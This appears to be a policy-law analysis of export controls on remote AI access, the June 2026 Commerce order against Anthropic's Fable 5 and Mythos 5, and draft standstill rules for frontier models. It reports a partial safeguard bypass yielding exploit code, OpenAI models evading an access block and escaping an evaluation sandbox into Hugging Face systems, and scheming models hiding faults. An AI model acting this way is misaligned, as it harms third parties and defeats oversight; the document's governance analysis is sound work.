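According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, a January 2011 BIS opinion meant that a cloud company could let a foreign national maintain its servers without making a deemed export of the customers' files on them. The company could still need a licence if that employee got access to other controlled software or technology. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the opinion was limited to the facts of the request, though BIS made clear that the cloud user is generally responsible for compliance.

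The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the arrangement most like an AI model behind an API. Customers sent data to a complete application on the provider's server and received processed data back, without downloading the application. The Bureau found no export of software, but said there "may be export of technology in this context".

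That reservation matters more for AI than for most software. An accounting program returns the customer's own figures in a new form, but a model can answer a short question with technical instructions the customer didn't have. The opinions give good reason to think that API access does not export the model, but they leave open whether a particular answer could export something else.

### Attempts to control remote access

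The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control law to remote use. Remote access includes a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection such as the internet (summary in Congress Docket, *Remote Access Security Act*). Foreign entities would need a BIS licence for this access (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was still listed in August (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*).

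If enacted, the bill would remove the main obstacle that the 2009 and 2014 opinions created. It would still not amount to a standstill, because the government would first have to control the model as an item, and the developer's American staff and customers could go on using it.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed part of the problem differently, announcing controls on advanced chips and servers that customers use remotely (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence requirement now covers advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

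The rule took effect on 19 November. It does not control AI models, but it shows that a regulator can control remote use without checking every user's passport. A data centre has far fewer corporate customers than individual users, and its operator can look up where a company has its headquarters.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

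Researchers at Amazon then found a prompt that partly did so. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

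Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers, to whom the order did not apply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it used through a transparent process set out in law.

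On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the requirement for Mythos 5. The new letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not lift the requirement for Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards, whose users were few enough for the government to name, came back first. On the same day OpenAI, at the government's request, began a limited preview of its next models.

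Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards. Anthropic had also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

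### Whether access to Fable was an export

Commerce based the order on two provisions. One lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out a mismatch between the first provision and the order, which cut off foreign persons from every country, including Canada, on the same terms.

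The more basic objection is that using Fable isn't a "release", because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, much as the customers in the 2014 opinion did. Mayer Brown notes that BIS's cloud opinions remain on its website and that companies have widely relied on them. The firm also argues that Congress would hardly be considering the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had power over remote access.

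Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can *distil* a model, meaning that it trains its own model on a huge number of the original's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. This is a good argument about what the current rules cover, but it does not show that distillation is harmless. A legislature writing a new rule could reasonably treat mass collection of answers as a form of access.

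The same essay discusses another route, suggested by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, in which a single answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. This fits BIS's 2014 reservation, but the June letter named the two models and no particular outputs.

The order had a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's own staff. The *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that access to the weights is probably a release of technology, so a foreign engineer who handled them could well have needed a licence if the weights were a controlled item. BIS had created a category for model weights in January 2025. The essay describes that rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown and Reddie describe it as unenforced, and BIS's published regulations still contain a provision on weights. The government had therefore given up the most natural basis for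 such an order a year before issuing it.

Some of the criticism was about procedure. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's consultation and public notice process, whether other models had the same ability, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. They also asked what would have to happen for Commerce to lift the order. A developer under a standstill would need answers to the same questions.

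Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, and that the models were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from certain restrictions.

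Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. No ruling appears to have settled whether remote access to a model is an export. Courts often dismiss a challenge once the disputed order is gone, although they can make an exception if the government is likely to do the same thing again.

### The government's defence

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does that kind of assessment. Other departments review licence applications, but they don't have to review a letter telling one company that it needs a licence, and they didn't review this one.

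Speed is the best argument for the government's approach. If a public model had given attackers a dangerous new ability, months of consultation would have been far too slow. The order also produced a fix within three weeks. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary framework.

There is little public evidence of such an emergency, though much of what is public comes from Anthropic. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the body Kessler cited thought well of the safeguards that supposedly made the order necessary.

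### Identity checks and time to make them

One rule about persons covers both staff and API customers. This is an advantage over the state AI laws, whose definition of "deploy" leaves out a company's own employees. But the rule requires the developer to know the identity of everyone with access.

How long it takes to check people's status depends on the group. A US employer already has documents showing each employee's right to work, so it could sort 5,000 staff within a day or two. The 50 API companies could check their own employees, but they would need instructions, contract terms and perhaps a few weeks. For 5 million members of the public, the developer would have to collect identity documents or buy a checking service. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June episode to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data.

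Even a good check makes many mistakes at this scale. If 4 million of the 5 million early users were foreign persons and the check were right 99% of the time, it would let in 40,000 foreign persons and lock out 10,000 Americans. If each mistake counted as a separate violation, the developer would have little choice but to exclude everyone, as Anthropic did.

BIS's rules on encryption software contain a more practical standard. A company that offers certain encryption software for download can avoid making an unauthorised export by taking adequate precautions. These include checking whether the request comes from a foreign government's internet address, giving notice of the export rules, and requiring the recipient to confirm that the software is not for government use. A determined spy could get past these measures, but the company knows in advance what it has to do.

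A standstill also has an advantage over the June order because it applies before the model has many users. Anthropic had to remove some people from a service that was already open to the public. A developer under a standstill starts with no users and can check that the rule permits each person before giving them access. Notice becomes a problem mainly when the reviewer has allowed a staged rollout and then wants to exclude some of the people in it.

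### Weights, configuration and outputs

The June letter covered "the model", and lawyers are still arguing about what that meant. A standstill should separate the things a person can reach, because they create different dangers:

| What the person can reach | What the person could do | Who needs it during the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it elsewhere | The few engineers who run and secure it |
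| Configuration, meaning its instructions, safeguards and tools | Change what the model does for everyone who uses it | Engineers who repair faults |
| Requests | Ask for anything that the configuration allows | Named testers |
| Outputs only | Use the answers, code or training data without touching the model | Testers who judge the results |

The table should include configuration because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights, and the difference in danger came from their safeguards. A tester permitted to use the filed model in its public form should not be able to switch off its safeguards without separate permission.

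Outputs need their own row because they can become training data for the filed model's successor. The team that trains the successor can receive this text as files without ever logging in to the filed model.

Export law and the European merger cases treat unused access differently. BIS does not count potential access as a release, whereas the Altice judgment suggests that an unused right of control can be enough for a breach. The merger approach suits a standstill better. Export control is concerned with whether knowledge has reached someone, but a standstill is meant to keep the developer from starting to put the model into use, and opening an account for a product team is a first step toward that.

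### Nationality as a sign of danger

Nationality makes some sense as a criterion if the reviewer is worried about a foreign government stealing the weights, but it is a poor guide to most other risks in the running case. For example, a faulty change to the developer's infrastructure does the same damage whatever the nationality of the engineer who approved it.

It also helps less against misuse than one might expect. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 50 dangerous attackers among 500 million users, 45 of the attackers and 400 million of the users are foreign persons. Excluding foreign persons would stop 90% of the attackers, but it would also exclude nearly 9 million harmless people for each attacker stopped. The remaining 100 million users would include 5 attackers, so the share of attackers would fall only from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 million. Limiting access to a random group of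 100,000 users would reduce the total danger much more, because such a group would contain 0.01 attackers on average. These figures assume that no excluded attacker borrows an American's account.

Nationality is a hard test to apply, even in export control. The rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who grew up in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. When a person's status is unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its archived guidance.

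Those ties are closer to the concern. Under the rule for foreign companies, substantive contacts include regular travel to an embargoed country, business relationships there, and a salary from there. Nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access" under the regulation. A reviewer worried about theft could require similar screening for everyone who can reach the weights, including US citizens, since a foreign intelligence service can recruit Americans too. Such screening would be too intrusive for ordinary testers who only send requests.

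### Rules based on roles and purposes

A *role-based* rule gives people access because of their job. Export control already does this in part. In an advisory opinion reproduced by the trade newsletter WTTL, BIS accepted that a foreign company's licence for certain technology also covered its regular employees while they worked temporarily at its American affiliate. The relief of 26 June likewise covered the foreign employees of named organisations without listing each employee.

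Roles are easy to check because a company has job descriptions, managers and account records. But people often do more than one job. An engineer may test the filed model in the morning and write product code in the afternoon, and a rule based only on role would allow both.

A *purpose-based* rule allows or forbids access according to what it is for. The draft clause is already a rule of this kind, since it permits testing, repair and security work and forbids other uses. The weakness is that two people can send the model the same request for different reasons. Someone who asks for a program that sorts invoices may be testing the model or may need the program. The purpose often becomes clear only when somebody deletes the answer or puts it into a product.

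| Early use | Rule based on nationality | Rule based on roles | Rule based on purposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Coding by 5,000 staff | American staff continue | Only named testers and maintainers have access | Testing is allowed, product work is not |
| (b) Training data for a successor | Allowed if Americans run the job | Allowed if people with approved roles run it, unless the rule limits their outputs | Forbidden |
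| (c) API access for 50 companies | Americans at these companies continue | Only approved testers have access | Allowed only for testing |
| (d) Release to 1% of users | Americans continue, after an identity check | Forbidden | Forbidden without a derogation |

The nationality column would leave much of the early use untouched. Roles and purposes work best together, with the role deciding who gets an account and the purpose deciding what may happen to the answers. The following paragraphs could be added to the draft clause:

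> 7. A developer gives access when it lets a person or software read or copy the model's weights, change its instructions, safeguards or tools, send it requests, or receive its outputs. Handing over a password or key counts as giving access to whatever it opens. Storing encrypted weights with a company that has no key does not count.
> 8. The developer must give the reviewer a list of all people and software with access, and keep it up to date. For each entry, the list must state the kind of access, the role and the permitted purpose. A person on the list may not use the model on behalf of someone who is not.
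> 9. If the reviewer withdraws permission from some users, it must state the danger, the users concerned and what would restore their access. It must allow enough time for any identity checks, unless waiting would expose people to serious harm.
> 10. A developer that takes the precautions agreed with the reviewer does not breach this clause merely because a user gives false information. It does breach the clause if it knows of a forbidden use, or of a high probability of one, and does not stop it.

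Paragraph 8 addresses the problem of the digital escorts. Because it includes software, it also covers an automated job that produces training data overnight. Paragraph 10 uses the standard of knowledge from BIS's 2009 opinion. Under that standard, a developer could not ignore a tester who sent 40,000 coding requests in a week, because few people test that much by hand.

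## Writing a rule for internal use

A list of testers and permitted purposes is easiest to apply to outsiders, who cannot access the model until the developer lets them. The developer's own engineers already have access, and the reviewer needs them to use the model for testing. For example, testing whether an agent can safely change a large program requires letting it change one. Those changes may then be worth keeping, especially if the program is used to train the next model.

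Building the next model is now a major use of AI inside these companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

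The loss from a standstill on internal use would be smaller than these figures suggest, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the filed model made them 20% faster than its predecessor does, they would lose about 12 days of work, measured at the old pace, over a 60-day wait.

### Harm before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars. A powerful model can endanger the public while only its developer has it. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model in secret, and the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm that staff or the model have already caused. METR therefore wanted developers,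 at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on two dangers. The first is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company automated its research with such a system, the system would have access to the training of its successors, and perhaps to the safety research meant to catch it. The second danger is that a company could gain great economic and political power from systems that outsiders don't know about. Stix and colleagues expect some companies to release less to keep that advantage, so a rule tied to release could miss the most capable systems.

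A 2025 paper recommends that companies check for scheming before using a system internally, give staff different levels of access according to need, and describe each system to selected government agencies before starting to use it. The paper acknowledges that little was publicly known about internal use, and its argument rests mostly on reasoning about future systems.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents with a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access and watched how the model behaved. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one evaluation, it got past a block on outside access and posted its work on a public website, although it had been told to report only inside the company. OpenAI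 paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored limited access.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a research model OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. A duty that began at release would never have applied to that model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident as a sign of growing risk, along with early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

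These are one company's accounts of its own failures, and they show that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, though not how common such failures are. They also reveal a weakness in the draft clause, which permits testing without specifying where it must take place. The July break-in and the public posting both happened during evaluations, so the clause also needs conditions for permitted testing.

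### Possible lines between testing and use

The draft clause separates testing from other work by purpose. A legislature that finds this too strict or too vague could draw the line elsewhere:

| Possible line | (a) Coding by 5,000 staff | (b) Training data for a successor | How a developer could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Forbidden once staff keep the code | Forbidden | Call ordinary work a test |
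| Number of users, such as 100 | Forbidden | Allowed | Let a few people run many agents |
| Amount of output | Forbidden within days | Forbidden for large data sets | Produce a small, well-chosen data set |
| Permissions | Allowed if the model can't change live systems | Allowed | Have staff copy the model's suggestions by hand |
| Reliance on the output | Forbidden, but perhaps only after weeks | Forbidden once the successor's training depends on the data | Keep the old model running as a nominal alternative |
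| Use in building a successor | Allowed for products, forbidden for training software | Forbidden | Describe shared code as product code |

Limiting the number of users works badly because a few engineers can direct an enormous amount of work. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluid flow, while a model was still at the research stage. A limit of 100 users would not have affected that project.

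Kwon and Casper suggest limiting *inference compute*, the computing that a developer uses to run a trained model. Servers record it automatically, and a limit also reduces how long the model is exposed to thieves. Suppose the developer in the running case needs 10 billion words of output for 60 days of testing, and the limit is set at that amount. If the agents of 5,000 programmers wrote a million words each per day, they would reach the limit by the end of day 2. But the quantity of output is a rough guide to danger. A few million words of excellent worked solutions would be far below the limit and could still improve the successor a great deal.

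A model's permissions are a better guide to the immediate harm it could do. A model that suggests code in a window can do much less damage than one that can change live systems or start a training run. Kwon and Casper also point to *helpful-only* models, which comply with any request and which companies often use internally for research. But neither limiting permissions nor banning helpful-only models would do much to stop a model from producing training data, because that only requires writing text to a file.

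Reliance matters most for lasting effects, but a reviewer may not discover it until the company objects to switching the model off. The undefined word "extensively" in the state laws has the same weakness. Checking whether staff keep or delete each piece of output would be safer.

Kwon and Casper describe the general trade-off. Rules based on what a system does target the danger more precisely, but regulators often have to rely on the company's own account. Mechanical limits are easier to check, but they can cover harmless work and miss dangerous work. For the running case, it seems best to combine an output limit, which would catch large-scale use early, with separate prohibitions on keeping the output and on using it to build a successor.

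### Systems that change every week

Even a good threshold is hard to apply if nobody can tell when the company crosses it. Kwon and Casper explain that a public product usually has numbered versions and release dates, partly because customers need it to stay stable. An internal system doesn't have to stay stable for customers, so engineers may train it further on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or combine it with other models. One assessed model may become several variants for different jobs. A system can start as an experiment and become essential without any single event that everyone would call deployment.

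Company-defined triggers for reassessment can miss a series of small changes. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March its abilities may be very different, even if the company considered each adjustment too small to report. If the share of test tasks a system completed rose by two percentage points each week, and the company reported only changes of at least five points, the system could gain 16 points in eight weeks without a report. A rule can prevent this by requiring the company to compare each version with the last one the reviewer assessed, instead of with the previous week's version.

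OpenAI has set a recognisable point at which its own models are deployed. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. At the research stage it stays in an isolated environment. Once staff can use it, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk.

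Before that step, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past coding work to see what the new model would have done. The company also installs the same filters it uses for the public, which are meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Before release, it runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and examines any warnings from staff use.

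A legislator could require every frontier developer to have these stages, since a company can record when a model leaves the isolated environment. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a model passes, under the oversight of a committee of its foundation's board. A model can also do valuable work without leaving isolation, as the 10,000 agents did, and generating training data could happen entirely at the research stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also supports an earlier check, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes.

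The following paragraphs would add recognisable events to the draft clause:

> (11) The developer must test the model in an isolated environment that it has described to the reviewer. Unless the reviewer agrees, the model may not reach the internet, live company systems or another model's training from that environment. (12) The model counts as in use whenever the developer moves it out of that environment, keeps its output for the developer's own or a customer's work, uses its output to train another model, or exceeds the amount of output in the testing plan. The developer may still train a model on that output if the new model's only task is to monitor or protect the filed one. (13) Approval for internal use covers the permissions and safeguards described in the filing. The developer must return to the reviewer before it adds a permission or removes a safeguard, and whenever the model's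 test results have risen by an agreed amount since the last review.

The exception in paragraph 12 is necessary because developers train filters on examples of what a model does wrong. Without the exception, the standstill would block some of the repairs the reviewer wants. Paragraph 13 applies after approval, when the weekly changes would otherwise make the review outdated.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

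Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. AI companies have done this in modest ways for years, for instance by having models write code that filters training data. Amodei is worried about the extreme case, in which models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

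The proposed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". During that time, nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models.

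In the running case, either wait would temporarily stop the generation of training data and any coding that serves capabilities research, but staff could keep writing code for the company's products. Some work serves both purposes. For example, making the company's servers 5% faster helps its customers and makes the next training run cheaper. The wording quoted above doesn't settle whether such work has to wait.

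The starting date is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the wait as a standstill, because the wait runs from the end of training, not from filing. If the developer spends 20 days preparing its application, Anthropic's 14-day wait would end six days before the review began. A 60-day wait would end on day 40 of a 60-day review, leaving 20 days in which the model could produce training data before the reviewer decides. A standstill should last until the reviewer decides, whatever deadline the law sets for the review.

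Under both versions, someone also has to judge whether a model is capable enough to be covered. A developer could produce a model much better than its own last one but slightly behind a rival's, and argue that it doesn't advance the frontier. The filing requirement avoids that argument, because the standstill would cover every model the developer has to file.

Critics have mostly attacked the length of the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during them. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. The Straits Times sees the shorter trial as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with their rivals, and reports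 that Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. Using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they find that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

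Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

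Gould and Bostock's estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI research will speed up. They also measure changes in the date of superintelligence, which matter more for a general slowdown than for a standstill. Even if a standstill hardly changed that date, it would keep a faulty model's output out of its successor until someone had looked for the fault. The time gained can also be useful. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used its training delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

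### How an in-house exemption became a route to the market

A legislature might exempt internal use and regulate only what reaches the public. American medical testing shows how that can go wrong. A *laboratory-developed test* is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. The FDA has regulated medical devices since 1976, including test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories. For decades it maintained that laboratory-developed tests were also devices, but it generally chose not to enforce its device rules against them. This was reasonable when most were simple tests that a hospital ran for its own patients.

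Theranos, a blood-testing company founded in 2003, used the same exemption to sell tests to the public. It collected blood at Walgreens pharmacies and tested it in its own laboratories. Because it did not sell its machines, it could offer most of its tests without FDA clearance. According to Arizona's attorney general, about 175,000 people in that state bought its tests between 2013 and 2016. Many results were unreliable, and in 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines.

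An AI model behind an API stays on the developer's servers, just as the Theranos machines stayed in the laboratory, and only the questions and answers travel. An exemption for models that "only the developer operates" would therefore let the 50 companies email their tasks to the developer's staff. Any exemption for internal use should end when an outsider gets the output for its own purposes, even if no outsider can log in.

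In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end its policy of non-enforcement and bring in-house tests under the device requirements over four years. Laboratories sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. The court held that these tests are professional services, not devices, so the statute had never given the agency this power. By then an industry had grown up under the non-enforcement policy. An AI regulator whose statute mentioned only "release" could face the same problem if it later tried to cover internal use through regulations or guidance. It is safer for the legislature to include internal use in the statute, even if the statute exempts most internal use at first.

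Strict control of in-house work can also do harm. In February 2020 many American laboratories could not use their own coronavirus tests because the FDA required emergency authorisation, a policy it relaxed at the end of the month. A standstill on internal use needs an exception that can be granted quickly when waiting is more dangerous, such as when the filed model is needed to repair a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

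### Regulating the developer as a whole

Theranos had a federal regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which certifies American laboratories as organisations instead of approving their individual tests. Its inspectors found problems at the company's California laboratory that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016. Inspecting the organisation worked, but only after Theranos had been selling tests for more than two years.

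Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a similar focus for AI in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in June 2025. Under *entity-based regulation*, duties depend on the company's characteristics, such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than on the computing used for one model.

This approach has advantages for internal use. A company's duty to isolate new models, screen staff and monitor agents would apply every day, so a regulator would not have to decide which weekly variant counts as a new model. The duty would also cover a developer whose latest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold in the state laws. Small companies that spend little would be exempt. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already use part of this idea in their revenue and spending thresholds.

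But company-wide regulation doesn't settle whether the developer may use this particular model on day 0. A company can have excellent security and still train a model with a dangerous fault. Spending is also an imperfect guide, because a small company might achieve a great deal with a cheap new method or by further training a freely available model.

The two approaches can be combined. Company-wide rules suit testing conditions such as the isolated environment, monitoring and access by outside evaluators, which change little from one model to the next. The standstill is still necessary for deciding when a particular model may leave isolation or help train another. A reviewer that has already inspected the company's testing arrangements could spend more of the 60 days on the model itself.

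### Would a ban reduce safety testing?

The OpenAI report that supports a standstill on internal use also provides the best practical objection to one. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the long-running model's failures, and the company found them because staff were using the model. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If the law had limited the model to artificial tests until approval, the reviewer might have approved it before anyone saw these failures, which would then have appeared after a much wider release.

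Replaying old work can provide some of the missing realism. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by recreating a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. A developer could likewise give the filed model thousands of coding tasks that its staff had finished with the previous model, and delete the results. But a recreated task never matches the original exactly, and old tasks can't include the new kinds of work that people will try with a more capable model.

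The reviewer should therefore be able to permit a small amount of real internal use:

> 14. The reviewer may permit an internal stage in which named staff use the model for real tasks. The developer must monitor every session and stop the stage if a failure listed in its plan occurs. Staff may not use the model to build another model. The developer must store the output separately and may use it only after approval. If the reviewer refuses approval, the developer must delete the output.

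Storing the output gives staff a reason to take the work seriously, because they can use that output on day 61 if the system is approved. If approval is refused, nobody has to search the company's products for the output, because it was never put there. This arrangement will not suit urgent work, but staff can do that with the previous model.

In the running case, the developer could spend the first 10 days on isolated tests and replayed tasks, then let 100 engineers use the model from day 11 to day 30. That would provide 2,000 person-days of use. If a serious failure occurred once in 1,000 person-days, there would be about an 86% chance of seeing at least one during this stage. If none occurred, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one failure in about 670 person-days. At that rate, 5,000 staff could still encounter seven or eight failures a day, so the developer should add users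 gradually after approval too.

Developers may also ask for an exemption for safety research, which Anthropic's 14-day wait does not affect. Studying the filed model is already part of testing. Letting that model do safety research on other models is riskier because, as Stix and colleagues warn, a scheming model could hide faults in the systems it is meant to check. If the reviewer allows this work, people or an approved model should check the results before anyone relies on them.

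The training data should stay out of the successor during the internal stage, but the reviewer may want to know whether that data would pass on the filed model's faults. To find out, the developer could train a small test model on a sample of the data in the isolated environment, examine the model, and then delete it. Paragraph 12 would require the reviewer's permission for this test, and the reviewer would have good reason to give it.

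## Handling early API access for selected customers

Outside companies can't use the filed model until the developer gives them accounts, so a standstill is easier to enforce against the 50 API customers than against the developer's own staff. Deciding which outsiders should still get accounts during the standstill is harder. A laboratory that tests the model for dangerous abilities and a bank that wants it to answer customers' emails would use the same API, and some of their requests might look alike. But the laboratory's findings help the reviewer decide, while the bank mainly gains a service it won't want to lose.

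### Who wants early access, and why

*Independent evaluators*, some of whom work for governments, look for faults and dangerous abilities and report what they find. Value the Markets' *OpenAI and Government Collaboration* describes August 2024 agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let researchers at the US AI Safety Institute study models before and after release and propose ways to reduce the risks. Giving evaluators access directly helps the review, because a reviewer with 60 days and a small staff needs this kind of help.

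*Defenders* maintain software that many people depend on. They want to use the model to find and repair flaws in that software before attackers have an equally capable tool. The reviewer learns little from this about whether the model is safe to release, but the repairs can reduce the harm a release would cause. Drug law similarly allows expanded access when no approved product can meet an urgent need.

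*Commercial testers* try the model in their own products and tell the developer what to improve. They find faults, but they choose tasks that matter to their business, report to the developer instead of the reviewer, and often become the model's first customers. They may also start very early. The day before OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July 2026, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quoted the chief executive of the start-up MagicPath AI, who had been testing the strongest model "for months". A preview for government-approved partners had begun only 12 days before.

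*Preview customers* pay to use the model for ordinary work. Their access differs from a full release only in its name and the short customer list. It pre-empts the review because the developer earns revenue and the customers come to depend on the model before the reviewer decides.

During a standstill, evaluators should have access, defenders should need special permission, and preview customers should wait. Commercial testers should also wait, unless the reviewer wants evidence from real use and includes them in a permitted stage. Early access programs tend to mix these groups, which makes the rule harder to apply.

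### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to release it generally but gave access to 11 outside launch partners, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, the hardware makers Apple, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the open-source software organisation the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026.

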